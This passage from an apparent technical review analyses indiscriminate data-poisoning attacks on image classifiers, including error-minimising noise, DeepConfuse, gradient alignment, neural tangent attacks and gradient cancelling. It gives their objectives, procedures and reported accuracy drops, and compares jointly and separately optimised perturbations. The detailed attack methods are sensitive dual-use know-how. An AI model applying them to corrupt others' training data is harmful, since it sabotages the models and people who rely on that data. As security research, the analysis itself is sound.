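Liu and colleagues returned to linear patterns in 2026 with a method that uses a linear classifier as the crafting model. They train the classifier $f$ on clean images, freeze it, and look for a perturbation $\delta$ for each image that minimises

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),u\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the perturbation alone, which is low when the classifier can predict the correct label from $\delta$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is low when the classifier's output for $x-\delta$ is close to $u$, which gives every class the same probability. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9 and release the image $x-\delta$. They intend the perturbation both to provide a shortcut and to hide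 the image's content from a linear classifier.

The method resembles an untargeted adversarial attack because it subtracts $\delta$. Reducing the first term moves $\delta$ towards the correct class, so subtracting $\delta$ moves the released image away from that class. An untargeted attack on the same classifier moves the image in nearly the same direction, but computes the class probabilities from the image instead of from $\delta$. The shortcut and adversarial approaches therefore overlap here, and the attacker can again compute each perturbation separately.

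The whole procedure took 40.53 seconds on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on the images scored 12.77%, and four other architectures scored between 14.05% and 20.32%. To check what the victim network had learned, Liu and colleagues added perturbations from the training set to unrelated clean test images. The network predicted the perturbation's label 96.36% of the time.

They propose that poisons in general work by making the victim behave more like a linear model, which limits its ability to learn complex features. They measured linearity indirectly, by how much accuracy the network lost under the fast gradient sign method, because Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed that attack's success to linear behaviour. At a test-time change of 1/255, a network trained with half its images poisoned lost 44.4 points of accuracy, compared with 28.0 points for a network trained only on the clean half.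 All eight poisons they tested made the drop in accuracy larger at this step size, by 9.60 to 25.44 points, and class-targeted adversarial poisons increased it most.

However, a network can also be vulnerable because its scores change steeply, whether or not they change linearly. The wrong-class explanation also predicts greater vulnerability, since victims that rely more on non-robust features should be easier to fool. Nor does the increase in vulnerability follow the strength of the poison, since self-ensemble protection produced the smallest increase even though it usually does more damage than the attack with one crafting model. A more direct test would compare the actual change in a network's scores with the change its gradient predicts.

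### Mutual information

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* looks for a measure that covers both separable and non-separable poisons. Let $Z$ be the feature vector that a network computes for a clean image and $Z'$ the one for its poisoned version. Their mutual information is

$$I(Z;Z')=\int\log\frac{dP_{Z,Z'}}{d(P_Z\times P_{Z'})}\,dP_{Z,Z'}$$

This compares the joint distribution of the two vectors, $P_{Z,Z'}$, with the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero if knowing one vector tells you nothing about the other. The paper's hypothesis is that effective poisons reduce this quantity.

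Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, so the experiments project the features onto single dimensions and use histograms. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.7122 for clean data, 0.6747 with random noise, 0.6400 with error-minimising noise, 0.5871 with adversarial poisons and 0.5622 with autoregressive noise. Across ten perturbed datasets, the rank correlation between the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy was 0.78. Those ten include harmless random noise and the paper's own attack, which was designed to reduce mutual information. Without these two, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only 0.57 across the remaining eight attacks.

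The new attack rests on an argument about covariance. Mutual information can be written as

$$I(Z;Z')=H(Z')-H(Z'\mid Z)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions with covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

$$H=\frac d2\log(2\pi e)+\frac12\log\det\Sigma$$

If the poisoned features of each class are roughly normally distributed, making them more alike shrinks their covariance $\Sigma$ and lowers their entropy. The paper uses this to derive an upper bound on mutual information, treating the conditional entropy $H(Z'\mid Z)$ as fixed once the attacker and victim have chosen their methods.

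The argument depends heavily on that assumption. If the network halved every number in $Z'$, the covariance would shrink, but both entropies would fall by the same amount and the mutual information would not change. The attack partly avoids this problem by mainly changing the angles between feature vectors, which do not depend on the vectors' lengths. It reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%.

The paper also added a penalty on mutual information to existing attacks. For error-minimising noise, the penalty lowered the estimated mutual information from 0.6400 to 0.5336 and the victim's accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. For adversarial poisons, accuracy fell from 11.21% to 10.01%. These results are better evidence than the correlation, although the penalty may also have changed the perturbations in other ways.

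Mutual information may indicate how far a poison has disrupted the features, but it cannot predict which classes a victim of adversarial poisoning will confuse, or explain why, because it does not take labels into account. A network could preserve all the information about an image and still mislabel every class.

### Which explanation fits adversarial poisons

The shortcut and wrong-class explanations both predict that the victim will fit the poisoned images and fail on clean ones, but they differ on what happens when the labels are changed. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled adversarial poisons, victims recovered most of their accuracy, so the added patterns must be useful for recognising real images. If the patterns were meaningless shortcuts, the victims would have stayed near chance, because they would still have learned the noise and ignored the content.

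Sandoval-Segura and colleagues provided further evidence in 2023 by examining the features inside poisoned networks. They froze every layer except the last, then trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. A high score means that the frozen layers compute something useful about clean images, even if the original last layer linked it to the wrong labels. They repeated this for every epoch of poisoned training and reported the best result:

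| What the frozen ResNet-18 layers had trained on | Accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 35.97% |
| Error-minimising noise, one per image | 39.56% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 43.31% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| Random noise, one per class | 66.79% |
| Class-targeted adversarial poisons | 69.99% |

With autoregressive and random class-wise noise, the useful features appeared in the first epochs and then deteriorated as the network learned the noise, whereas with adversarial poisons they kept improving during training, even as the original network's accuracy on clean images fell below chance. The wrong-class explanation predicts this, since the victim learns real features but attaches them to the wrong labels. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found similar results for adversarial poisons with three other architectures, where accuracy with a new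 last layer ranged from 64.73% to 71.70%.

The experiment does not offer a practical way to exploit poisoned data, because someone with 5,000 clean images could train on those alone. In the 2022 paper on autoregressive noise, a ResNet-18 trained that way reached 81.01% accuracy.

The wrong-class argument does not explain why a victim relies more on the added features than on an animal's visible shape. The shortcut explanation may still fill this gap, because a pattern that recurs in every image of a class is easier to learn than shapes that vary between photographs. This would also help explain why class-targeted poisons, whose perturbations are more consistent, did much more damage on ImageNet than untargeted ones. Measuring how separable the two sets of ImageNet perturbations are would test that link.

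## Methods that optimise all the perturbations together

A victim network trains on the whole poisoned dataset, so every perturbation alters the trained weights, which determine what the other perturbations do. An attacker who computes each perturbation separately ignores this interaction. Several methods are designed to use it, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the effect of training, because calculating it exactly takes so much computation.

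### How one perturbation changes the effect of another

A model with a single weight is enough to show the interaction. Suppose the model predicts $y$ as $wx$ and fits two training points, both with $x=1$ and $y=1$. The least-squares weight is

$$w=\frac{x_1y_1+x_2y_2}{x_1^2+x_2^2}=1$$

If an attacker moves $x_1$ from 1 to 2, the weight falls to 0.6. Moving $x_2$ to 2 as well lowers it only to 0.5. The second change has a quarter of the effect of the first, though on its own it would have had the same effect. With changes of 0.01 instead of 1, the first lowers the weight by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0049. Small changes interact much less than large ones, so their effects are nearly additive.

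### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from robust statistics that estimates, without retraining the model, how the trained weights would change if one training point changed slightly. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights after training on clean data, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the weights. The matrix $M_i=\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(F(x_i;\hat\theta),y_i)$ describes how changing the pixels of image $i$ changes the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights.

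At the minimum, the gradients of all the training images sum to zero. A small perturbation $\delta_i$ changes the gradient of its image by about $M_i\delta_i$, and the weights must then move by some amount $\Delta\theta$ to bring the sum back to zero:

$$nH\,\Delta\theta+\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_i\delta_i\approx 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta\approx-\frac1n H^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_i\delta_i$$

Koh and Liang give this formula for a single perturbed point, and the sum over many points follows from the same expansion. The loss on clean images therefore changes by approximately

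$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\cdot\delta_i,\qquad\text{where}\qquad g_i=-\frac1n M_i^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$$

Each term contains only one perturbation, so to first order the attacker can choose each perturbation separately. The best choice within the budget is $\delta_i=\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(g_i)$, which has the same form as the fast gradient sign method. The vector $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the same for all images, so the attacker computes it once and reuses it, much as adversarial poisoning reuses one crafting model.

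The perturbations interact at second order, through the term $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}H_{\text{clean}}\Delta\theta$ in the clean loss, where $H_{\text{clean}}$ is the Hessian of that loss. Since $\Delta\theta$ is a sum over images, this term contains a product for every pair of images, about 1.25 billion pairs on CIFAR-10. The matrices $H$ and $M_i$ also change as the weights move, so a $g_i$ computed at the clean weights gradually becomes less accurate.

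### Why the approximation is unreliable for deep networks

The derivation assumes that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and that training has reached the minimum. Deep networks usually break these assumptions. Their Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, so the loss curves downwards in some directions. The formula then no longer describes a return to a minimum. Koh and Liang add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian to prevent negative eigenvalues.

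With this correction, they predicted how the loss on a test image would change when they removed a training point and continued training a convolutional network. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. But the network had only 2,616 weights and trained on a tenth of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and they removed only one point at a time.

An availability attack changes every image. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) noted in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group of training points can move the weights so far that the first-order influence estimate becomes inaccurate. They added second-order terms, which improved the estimates for linear models. Koh and Liang acknowledge that their method requires that the model not change too much. A successful availability attack violates this condition, since a network whose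 accuracy has fallen from 94% to 10% is very different from one trained on clean data. The victim also starts from new random weights, so it may reach a different minimum.

The approximation works much better when only the last layer of a network learns, because that makes training a convex problem. Koh and Liang froze the other layers of a large image classifier and trained the last one on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. They then moved a training image in the direction of the sign of its influence on a chosen test image, retrained the last layer, and repeated this 100 times. The changes were so small that they disappeared when the pixel values were rounded to 8 bits. Altering one training image was enough to reverse the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Altering ten was enough for all but one. Each attack used different poisons to target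 a single test image, so these results do not show that the method could lower accuracy on all images at once.

### One poison point at a time

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had used essentially the same gradient five years earlier, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). They added a poison point to the training set, trained the support vector machine, moved the point in the direction that raised the error, and repeated the process. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single point raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%.

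The conditions favoured the attacker. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) note in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that the training set had only 100 images, so one point was 1% of the data. Koh and Liang say that the poison points were obviously altered. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set but kept the share of poison points at 3%, the attack weakened.

An attacker who optimises points one after another gets limited coordination. The attacker can fit each new point to the earlier ones, but does not go back and adjust those. The computation also grows with the number of points.

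Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) extended the approach to neural networks in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. Their method differentiates the training procedure, which requires the weights from every training step in reverse order. Storing them all would take too much memory, so the method reconstructs them by running training backwards from the final weights. However, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that even plain stochastic gradient descent is not reversible in general, and that rounding errors make the reconstruction less accurate.

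Lu and colleagues tested back-gradient optimisation, which had looked effective on training sets of 1,000 images, on the full MNIST dataset. With 3% added poison, it lowered accuracy by 2.53 points for a logistic regression, 0.37 points for a three-layer network and only 0.09 points for a small convolutional network. The attack on the convolutional network took 2,153 hours (about 90 days).

### Error-minimising noise

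The method of Huang and colleagues is much cheaper because it never differentiates through training. It solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta;\theta),y\big)\Big]$$

Both minimisations lower the same training loss. The attacker alternates between them:

1. Train the model for a small, fixed number of steps on the images with their current noise.
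2. Freeze the model and run PGD on every image, stepping towards a lower loss on the correct label.
3. Return to the first step, and stop when the model's error on the perturbed images falls below a chosen threshold.

Huang and colleagues keep the first step short because they found that the noise works only if the model's training is limited. The short step probably stops the model from learning much of the visible content before the noise makes that content unnecessary.

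The method relies on the idea that a network learns little from an image whose loss is already close to zero. Its objective includes no clean images, so it does not maximise the victim's error on them. During the second step the model is fixed and each image's gradient depends only on its own noise, so one perturbation can affect another only by changing the model in the next round of training. If the attacker skipped these rounds, the procedure would compute each perturbation separately.

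Huang and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 image a different perturbation, and the four architectures they tested reached accuracies between 18.89% and 29.00%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 60.42% to 12.20%. The noise remained effective throughout training, so early stopping did not help the victim. Yu and colleagues found that generating it for CIFAR-10 took about an hour.

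### A noise generator trained along the victim's trajectory

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, tried to directly maximise the error on clean images. Their method, DeepConfuse, is the L2C attack in the comparisons by Tao and colleagues. The attacker optimises the weights $\xi$ of a generator, a neural network $g_\xi$ that takes a clean image and outputs its perturbation, instead of optimising the pixels of each perturbation. The generator's last layer keeps every perturbation within the budget.

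The attack consists of 500 trials. In each one, the attacker starts a new classifier with random weights and trains it on perturbed images while keeping the generator fixed. The program records the classifier's weights $\theta_i$ and the batch of images at every step. It then goes through this record again and makes two calculations at each step:

$$\theta'=\theta_i-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+g_\xi(x);\theta_i),y\big)$$

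$$\xi\leftarrow\xi+\beta\,\nabla_\xi\mathcal{L}\big(F(x;\theta'),y\big)$$

The first step makes a trial update to the classifier on the perturbed batch. The second changes the generator so that this update would leave the classifier with a higher loss on the same images without noise. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the learning rates. Feng and colleagues separated the two stages because the networks did not converge when updated alternately. A second version of the algorithm saves memory by updating a copy of the generator while the classifier trains, instead of storing the classifier's training record.

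As an approximation, the method treats each perturbation as affecting only the next set of weights. In the second calculation, the gradient with respect to the generator's output for image $i$ contains $-\alpha M_i^{\top}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$, with $M_i$ evaluated at the current weights. This is the influence formula with the inverse Hessian replaced by a constant. The estimate ignores later training steps, but it applies at every stage of training, whereas an influence function describes only the end.

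The perturbations are linked because they all contribute to the classifier's training and all come from the same generator. A change to the generator that helps with one image also alters the noise for the others. The generator can also perturb new images without further optimisation. To check what the classifier had learned, Feng and colleagues gave it only the noise generated for CIFAR-10 test images. The classifier identified the class of the original image 72.98% of the time, although the generator had never seen those images or their labels.

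With a budget of 0.032, about 8/255, the attack lowered the accuracy of a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 77.28% to 28.77%. On MNIST, where the budget was 0.3, accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25%. The accuracy of a classifier for two ImageNet classes fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though the results varied by about 11 points between runs. Yu and colleagues report the same 28.77% for L2C in their ResNet-18 table. They may have copied it from the 2019 paper, in which case the figure is for a smaller and less accurate network than ResNet-18.

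The 500 training runs explain why Tao and colleagues needed more than five days to generate the perturbations.

### Gradient alignment

A few months before *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, the same group published *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), which adapted the targeted attack from *Witches' Brew* to lower accuracy on all images. The group chose perturbations that make a training step on the poisoned images resemble a step that would harm the model, without simulating the victim's training.

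The attacker trains a crafting model on clean data and freezes its weights $\theta^*$. The harmful step comes from the reversed loss

$$\mathcal{L}'=-\log(1-p_y)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. This loss is low when the model considers the correct label unlikely. The ordinary loss is almost flat on images that the model already classifies confidently, while the reversed loss is steep there, so it gives a useful gradient even after training has finished. Let $T$ be the total gradient of the reversed loss on the clean images, and $G$ the total gradient of the ordinary loss on the perturbed ones:

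$$T=\sum_i\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}'\big(F(x_i;\theta^*),y_i\big),\qquad G=\sum_i\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),y_i\big)$$

The attacker minimises $1-\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients $T$ and $G$. If they point in the same direction, a victim that lowers its loss on the poisoned images also lowers the reversed loss on clean images, and so becomes less likely to label those clean images correctly.

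$T$ does not depend on the perturbations, so the attacker computes it only once. The rest of the attack resembles ordinary adversarial poisoning, with 240 steps of a sign-based optimiser, eight restarts and data augmentation inside the attack. But each step takes more computation, because the program has to compute a gradient with respect to the weights and then differentiate that gradient with respect to the pixels.

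The method aligns the gradients only at the crafting model's weights. A victim model starts from different weights and passes through thousands of other settings during training, so the attack depends on the alignment carrying over to them. *Witches' Brew* cites earlier research that found gradient alignment often transfers between different weights and even between architectures.

The formula shows where the perturbations interact. If $G_i$ is the contribution of image $i$ to $G$, a small change to $\delta_i$ changes the cosine by

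$$\frac{1}{\lVert G\rVert}\big\langle \hat T-\cos\varphi\,\hat G,\ \partial G_i\big\rangle$$

where $\hat T$ and $\hat G$ are $T$ and $G$ scaled to length one. The vector $\hat T-\cos\varphi\,\hat G$ is the part of the target that is perpendicular to the current total gradient. Each image therefore moves towards whatever the whole set still lacks, which is a real form of coordination.

The attacker can easily remove this dependence between the perturbations by treating $\lVert G\rVert$ as a constant. The vector then becomes $\hat T$, and the attacker can compute each perturbation separately. Fowl and colleagues wanted this version for social media companies, which receive photographs one at a time and cannot hold them back to optimise them together. Because the optimiser uses only the sign of the gradient, they could prove that both versions take the same step for a pixel if its effect on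 the length of the total gradient is small enough compared with its effect on the alignment. The separate version did more damage in both of their comparisons.

Gradient alignment with a budget of 8/255 lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.16% to 36.83%. When Fowl and colleagues trained the victim models with an independent program, with settings the attack had not anticipated, the ResNet-18 scored 55.34% and four other architectures scored between 48.27% and 55.49%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 65.70% to 37.58%. Fowl and colleagues had to craft the ImageNet poisons in batches of 25,000 and recompute the target gradient for each batch, so even the joint version coordinated the perturbations only within a batch.

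### Neural tangent attacks

Yuan and Wu introduced neural tangent generalisation attacks (NTGA) in 2021. These replace the inner training problem with a formula. As a neural network's layers become wider, its behaviour during training approaches that of a kernel method, a simpler model that makes predictions from the similarities between images. The similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel, is

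$$K(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla_\theta F(x;\theta),\,\nabla_\theta F(x';\theta)\big\rangle$$

Two images are similar if a training step on one would also change the network's output for the other. In the limit of infinite width, $K$ stays constant during training. If the network's outputs start at zero and it trains with squared error, its prediction for an image $x$ after time $t$ is

$$F_t(x)=K(x,X')\,K(X',X')^{-1}\Big(I-e^{-\eta tK(X',X')}\Big)Y$$

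where $X'$ is the set of perturbed training images, $Y$ contains their labels and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The attacker can therefore calculate the loss on clean images without training anything, and follow its gradient with respect to all the perturbations.

This method has the most explicit interactions of the four perturbation methods. The matrix $K(X',X')$ has an entry for every pair of training images, and inverting it makes each prediction depend on all of them. This also makes the method computationally demanding. For CIFAR-10, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of images. An attacker can split the data into blocks to reduce the computation, but this removes the interactions between blocks.

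The weak point of the kernel approach is its assumption of infinite width. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), Tsilivis and Kempe used the kernel to attack trained networks at test time. They call this a "training free" attack because the kernel is available before training, and they found it about as effective as direct attacks for wide networks that behave like their kernel. But they also found that the perturbations from the kernel and those from direct attacks became less similar as training went on. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) concludes from this that the infinite-width kernel is a poor substitute for a real network under attack. Poisoning may have the same problem, since the kernel does not describe how a finite network learns new features.

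In the comparisons described earlier, NTGA did less damage to a ResNet-18 than error-minimising noise. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, also found that several newer attacks outperform it. They consider NTGA the first well-known attack of its kind that does not require knowing the victim's model. Whether it was first depends on how one classifies DeepConfuse, which Feng and colleagues had already tested on several architectures other than those used to create the attack.

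### Adding points instead of perturbing images

Lu and colleagues (2022) studied a different kind of attacker, who leaves the victim's clean images unchanged and adds poisoned ones. The number of poisoned images is set as a share of the clean training set. Each keeps the correct label of the photograph it comes from, but its pixel changes have no fixed limit.

They describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which one player moves first and the other responds. The attacker leads by choosing the poison points, and the victim follows by training on the clean and poisoned data together. Let $f$ be the victim's training loss, $\ell$ its loss on separate clean images, $x$ the poison points and $w$ the victim's weights. The attacker raises $\ell$ by following the total gradient

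$$D_x\ell=-\nabla_{wx}f\,\big(\nabla^2_{ww}f\big)^{-1}\nabla_w\ell$$

This is the same influence formula that Koh and Liang apply to a model that has finished training. Lu and colleagues recompute it as the victim's weights change. In each round, the attacker takes one step along the total gradient and the victim takes 20 ordinary training steps. The attacker computes the product of the inverse Hessian and $\nabla_w\ell$ with conjugate gradient, an iterative method that doesn't require constructing the Hessian.

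As in DeepConfuse, a generator network produces the poisons, in this case from an image and its label. The attacker first trains the generator to reproduce clean images, so that its output looks natural, and then adjusts its weights to increase the damage. Lu and colleagues say this allows the "simultaneous and coordinated generation" of tens of thousands of poison points, and the running time does not increase with their number. With 3% added poison, the results were:

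| Victim | Clean accuracy | Drop in points | Attack time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 2.79 | 1.1 hours |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 1.50 | 15 hours |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 1.11 | 75 hours |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 4.29 | 42 hours |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 162 hours |

The attack did much more damage to neural networks than back-gradient optimisation and took far less time. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attacker adds only 1,260 points on MNIST and 1,050 on CIFAR-10. These results do not show that coordination between the points was responsible for the damage. The biggest drop in the table came from an attack that was only partly coordinated. To attack larger models such as the ResNet-18, Lu and colleagues divided the data into eight parts and ran the attack separately on each, so the poisons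 in different parts were not optimised together.

There is better evidence that the attacker needs to anticipate the victim's response. When Lu and colleagues kept the victim's weights fixed during the attack, the poisons lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by only 0.02 points. Updating the weights with one training step per round increased the drop to 1.01 points, and 20 steps increased it to 1.50.

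### How much damage added points can do

In a second paper, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) asked whether such small drops came from weak attacks or from a limit that no attack could overcome. They imagined an attacker who wants the victim's training to end at particular harmful weights $w$. Training can stop at $w$ only if the total gradient there is zero, so the gradients of the poison points must cancel those of the clean images.

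For logistic regression with two classes, a single point can contribute only so much to this cancellation. If $t$ is the model's score for the point, with a positive sign when the point is on the correct side, the component of its gradient along $w$ is

$$-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}}\ \ge\ -0.278$$

however extreme the point is. If the clean images have an average component of $a>0$, the number of poison points per clean image must be at least

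$$\tau=\frac{a}{0.278}$$

Weights that misclassify clean images more confidently have a larger $a$ and therefore need more poison. Below the threshold, no set of points, however well coordinated, can make training settle at these weights. Lu and colleagues derive a similar condition for neural networks, but there it is only necessary, so enough poison does not guarantee that the attacker can reach the chosen weights.

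The threshold also helps explain why perturbing the whole training set does much more damage than adding a few poisoned points, since an attacker who changes every image has no clean gradients to cancel.

The 2023 paper turns the same condition into an attack, gradient cancelling. The attacker first finds harmful weights by changing a trained model directly, then keeps those weights fixed and adjusts all the poison points until the total gradient is as close to zero as possible. Each point's update depends on what remains of that total, so the points coordinate in much the same way as in gradient alignment. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-18 lost on CIFAR-10. It includes gradient matching, the method on which gradient alignment is based.

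| Poison points per 100 clean images | Gradient cancelling | 2022 attack | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.73 | 5.54 | 6.01 |
| 10 | 16.40 | 6.28 | 7.62 |
| 100 | 18.33 | 17.21 | 9.80 |

The earlier attack had therefore not reached the limit. Gradient cancelling does not update the victim's weights during the attack, so a good choice of target weights can make added points effective without anticipating each stage of training. Setting the model's weights directly to that target lowered accuracy by 21.69 points, so even a perfect attack towards it could not have lowered accuracy much more.

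Some of the effect depends on unrealistic images. When Lu and colleagues limited pixel values in the MNIST experiments to the range found in clean images, the damage to the convolutional network with 3% poison fell from 9.55 points to 5.87.

### Exact gradients through training

All these methods approximate the effect of training. Exact gradients might work better, and Engstrom and colleagues found a practical way to compute them in 2025. Their algorithm saves the state of training at a few points, then works backwards and repeats short stretches of training to recover the states in between. With $T$ updates and a chosen constant $k$, each gradient takes about $1+\log_k T$ training runs and on the order of $k\log_k T$ stored states. For the 39,000 updates of a typical CIFAR-10 run and $k=10$, that is about six runs and roughly 50 stored states.

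Exact gradients were not enough, however, because with standard training procedures they were often infinite and generally unhelpful. A tiny change to the training data could alter the gradient drastically, so a correct gradient predicted little about the effect of even a small step. Engstrom and colleagues therefore redesigned the training procedure so that its outcome changed more smoothly with the data. The same instability may have limited the earlier methods, in addition to the errors in their approximations.

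With these changes, they lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78% in the setting that Lu and colleagues had studied. They report that gradient cancelling, the best previous attack, lowered it by only about one point, to 91%, whereas Lu and colleagues measured a loss of 13.73 points with 3% poison. The two groups may have used different limits on the poison images or different victims, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

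## Are separately computed perturbations weaker?

In most comparisons on CIFAR-10, a separately computed attack has done more damage than the jointly optimised ones. An attacker who could solve the two-level problem exactly would do at least as much damage by optimising the perturbations jointly, because the victim trains on all the images at once, but nobody can solve that problem exactly for a deep network.

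### The argument for joint optimisation

Let $J(\delta)$ be the attacker's objective, which is the average loss on clean images of a victim trained with the perturbations $\delta$:

$$J(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y\big)\Big]$$

Let $\delta^{\text{joint}}$ be the collection of perturbations that maximises $J$ within the budget, and let $\delta^{\text{sep}}$ be any collection that an attacker computes one image at a time within the same budget. The joint attacker could have chosen $\delta^{\text{sep}}$ too, so

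$$J(\delta^{\text{joint}})=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}J(\delta)\ \ge\ J(\delta^{\text{sep}})$$

The proof needs no assumptions about networks or images, but it doesn't establish the size of the difference, which could be zero. The influence formula implies that the combined effect of small perturbations is close to the sum of their separate effects, so coordination helps only through the smaller second-order terms.

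The guarantee also concerns loss, whereas researchers report accuracy. Suppose there are two classes and one victim gives the correct label a probability of 40% on every test image. It gets every image wrong, with an average loss of 0.92. Another victim is almost certain of the correct label on half the images and gives it a probability of 1% on the rest. It gets half the images right, but its average loss is about 2.30. An attacker who maximised the loss exactly would prefer the second victim, even though it is more accurate.

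### Why practical attacks lose the guarantee

In practice, a joint attacker maximises an approximation $\hat J$. Suppose $\hat J$ never differs from $J$ by more than $c$, and $\hat\delta$ is the collection that maximises $\hat J$. Then

$$J(\hat\delta)\ \ge\ \hat J(\hat\delta)-c\ \ge\ \hat J(\delta^{\text{sep}})-c\ \ge\ J(\delta^{\text{sep}})-2c$$

The joint attack can therefore do worse than the separate one by up to $2c$. For example, suppose $c=0.6$, and the separate perturbations cause a clean loss of 3.0, the best joint ones 3.2, and a third collection 2.1. The approximation might estimate these losses as 2.4, 2.6 and 2.7, respectively. The attacker would then choose the third collection, which actually causes the lowest clean loss.

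The joint methods all have approximation errors of this kind. Error-minimising noise leaves clean images out of its objective, DeepConfuse accounts for only one training step ahead, gradient alignment uses a single set of weights, and NTGA assumes infinitely wide networks. Adversarial poisoning also approximates the two-level problem, and in theory less closely, because it leaves out the victim's training altogether, but that does not make its perturbations less damaging.

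An attacker could restore the guarantee by starting from separately computed perturbations and keeping a joint change only if it raised the clean loss of newly trained victims. Every check would need at least one full training run, which the approximations are meant to avoid.

The gradient-alignment work described earlier is the most direct test of coordination. It twice compared joint and separate versions of the same objective, and the separate version did more damage both times. Most other comparisons change both the objective and how the attacker computes the perturbations, so they can show which attack is stronger but not whether coordination is the reason.

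### Comparisons from 2021

Fowl and colleagues compared their attack with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-18 victim:

| Attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| TensorClog | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment | 53.67% |
| DeepConfuse | 31.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.85% |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | 7.25% |
| Adversarial, untargeted | 6.25% |

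TensorClog, a 2019 attack, tries to make the training gradients vanish so that the network stops learning. Its poor result is not evidence against joint optimisation in general. The other three earlier methods account for how the images act together, and the best of them left the victim with about three times the accuracy that adversarial poisoning did. The adversarial figure is for the untargeted attack and comes from one of the better sets of poisons, but the more stable class-targeted attack also beat error-minimising noise by more than 12 points.

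The DeepConfuse figure may understate how strong that method is. Tao and colleagues used the same budget and victim architecture but measured about half that victim accuracy. In their experiment, DeepConfuse tied with separately computed perturbations.

On ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues trained victims for 40 epochs to match the earlier gradient-alignment experiment. Accuracy was 65.70% with clean data, 37.58% with gradient alignment and 1.57% with class-targeted adversarial poisons. The common target for each class probably accounts for most of the gap between the two attacks. Untargeted adversarial poisons, which the attacker also computes separately, left a victim with 36.63% accuracy after 100 epochs, almost the same as gradient alignment. Class-targeted poisons with half the budget still reduced accuracy to 3.57%.

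A third comparison used photographs of faces. The attacker poisoned all the training images of 50 people and left those of 10,525 others clean. A network trained on this data recognised the 50 people in clean photographs 8% of the time with class-targeted adversarial poisons, and 16% of the time with error-minimising noise. However, Fowl and colleagues made their adversarial poisons by attacking a network already trained on WebFace, the dataset that contains the 50 people's faces. Huang and colleagues, whose paper reports the same 16%, made their noise using photographs of 100 people from a different dataset. Some of the difference in recognition rates may therefore come from the data used to make the poisons.

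### Why two papers from 2021 disagree

Huang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about adversarial noise a few months earlier. They ran 20 steps of PGD against a trained ResNet-18 for each CIFAR-10 image, with the usual budget of 8/255. When each image had its own perturbation, the victim still learned to classify clean images. They concluded that only error-minimising noise was effective among the kinds of sample-wise noise they compared.

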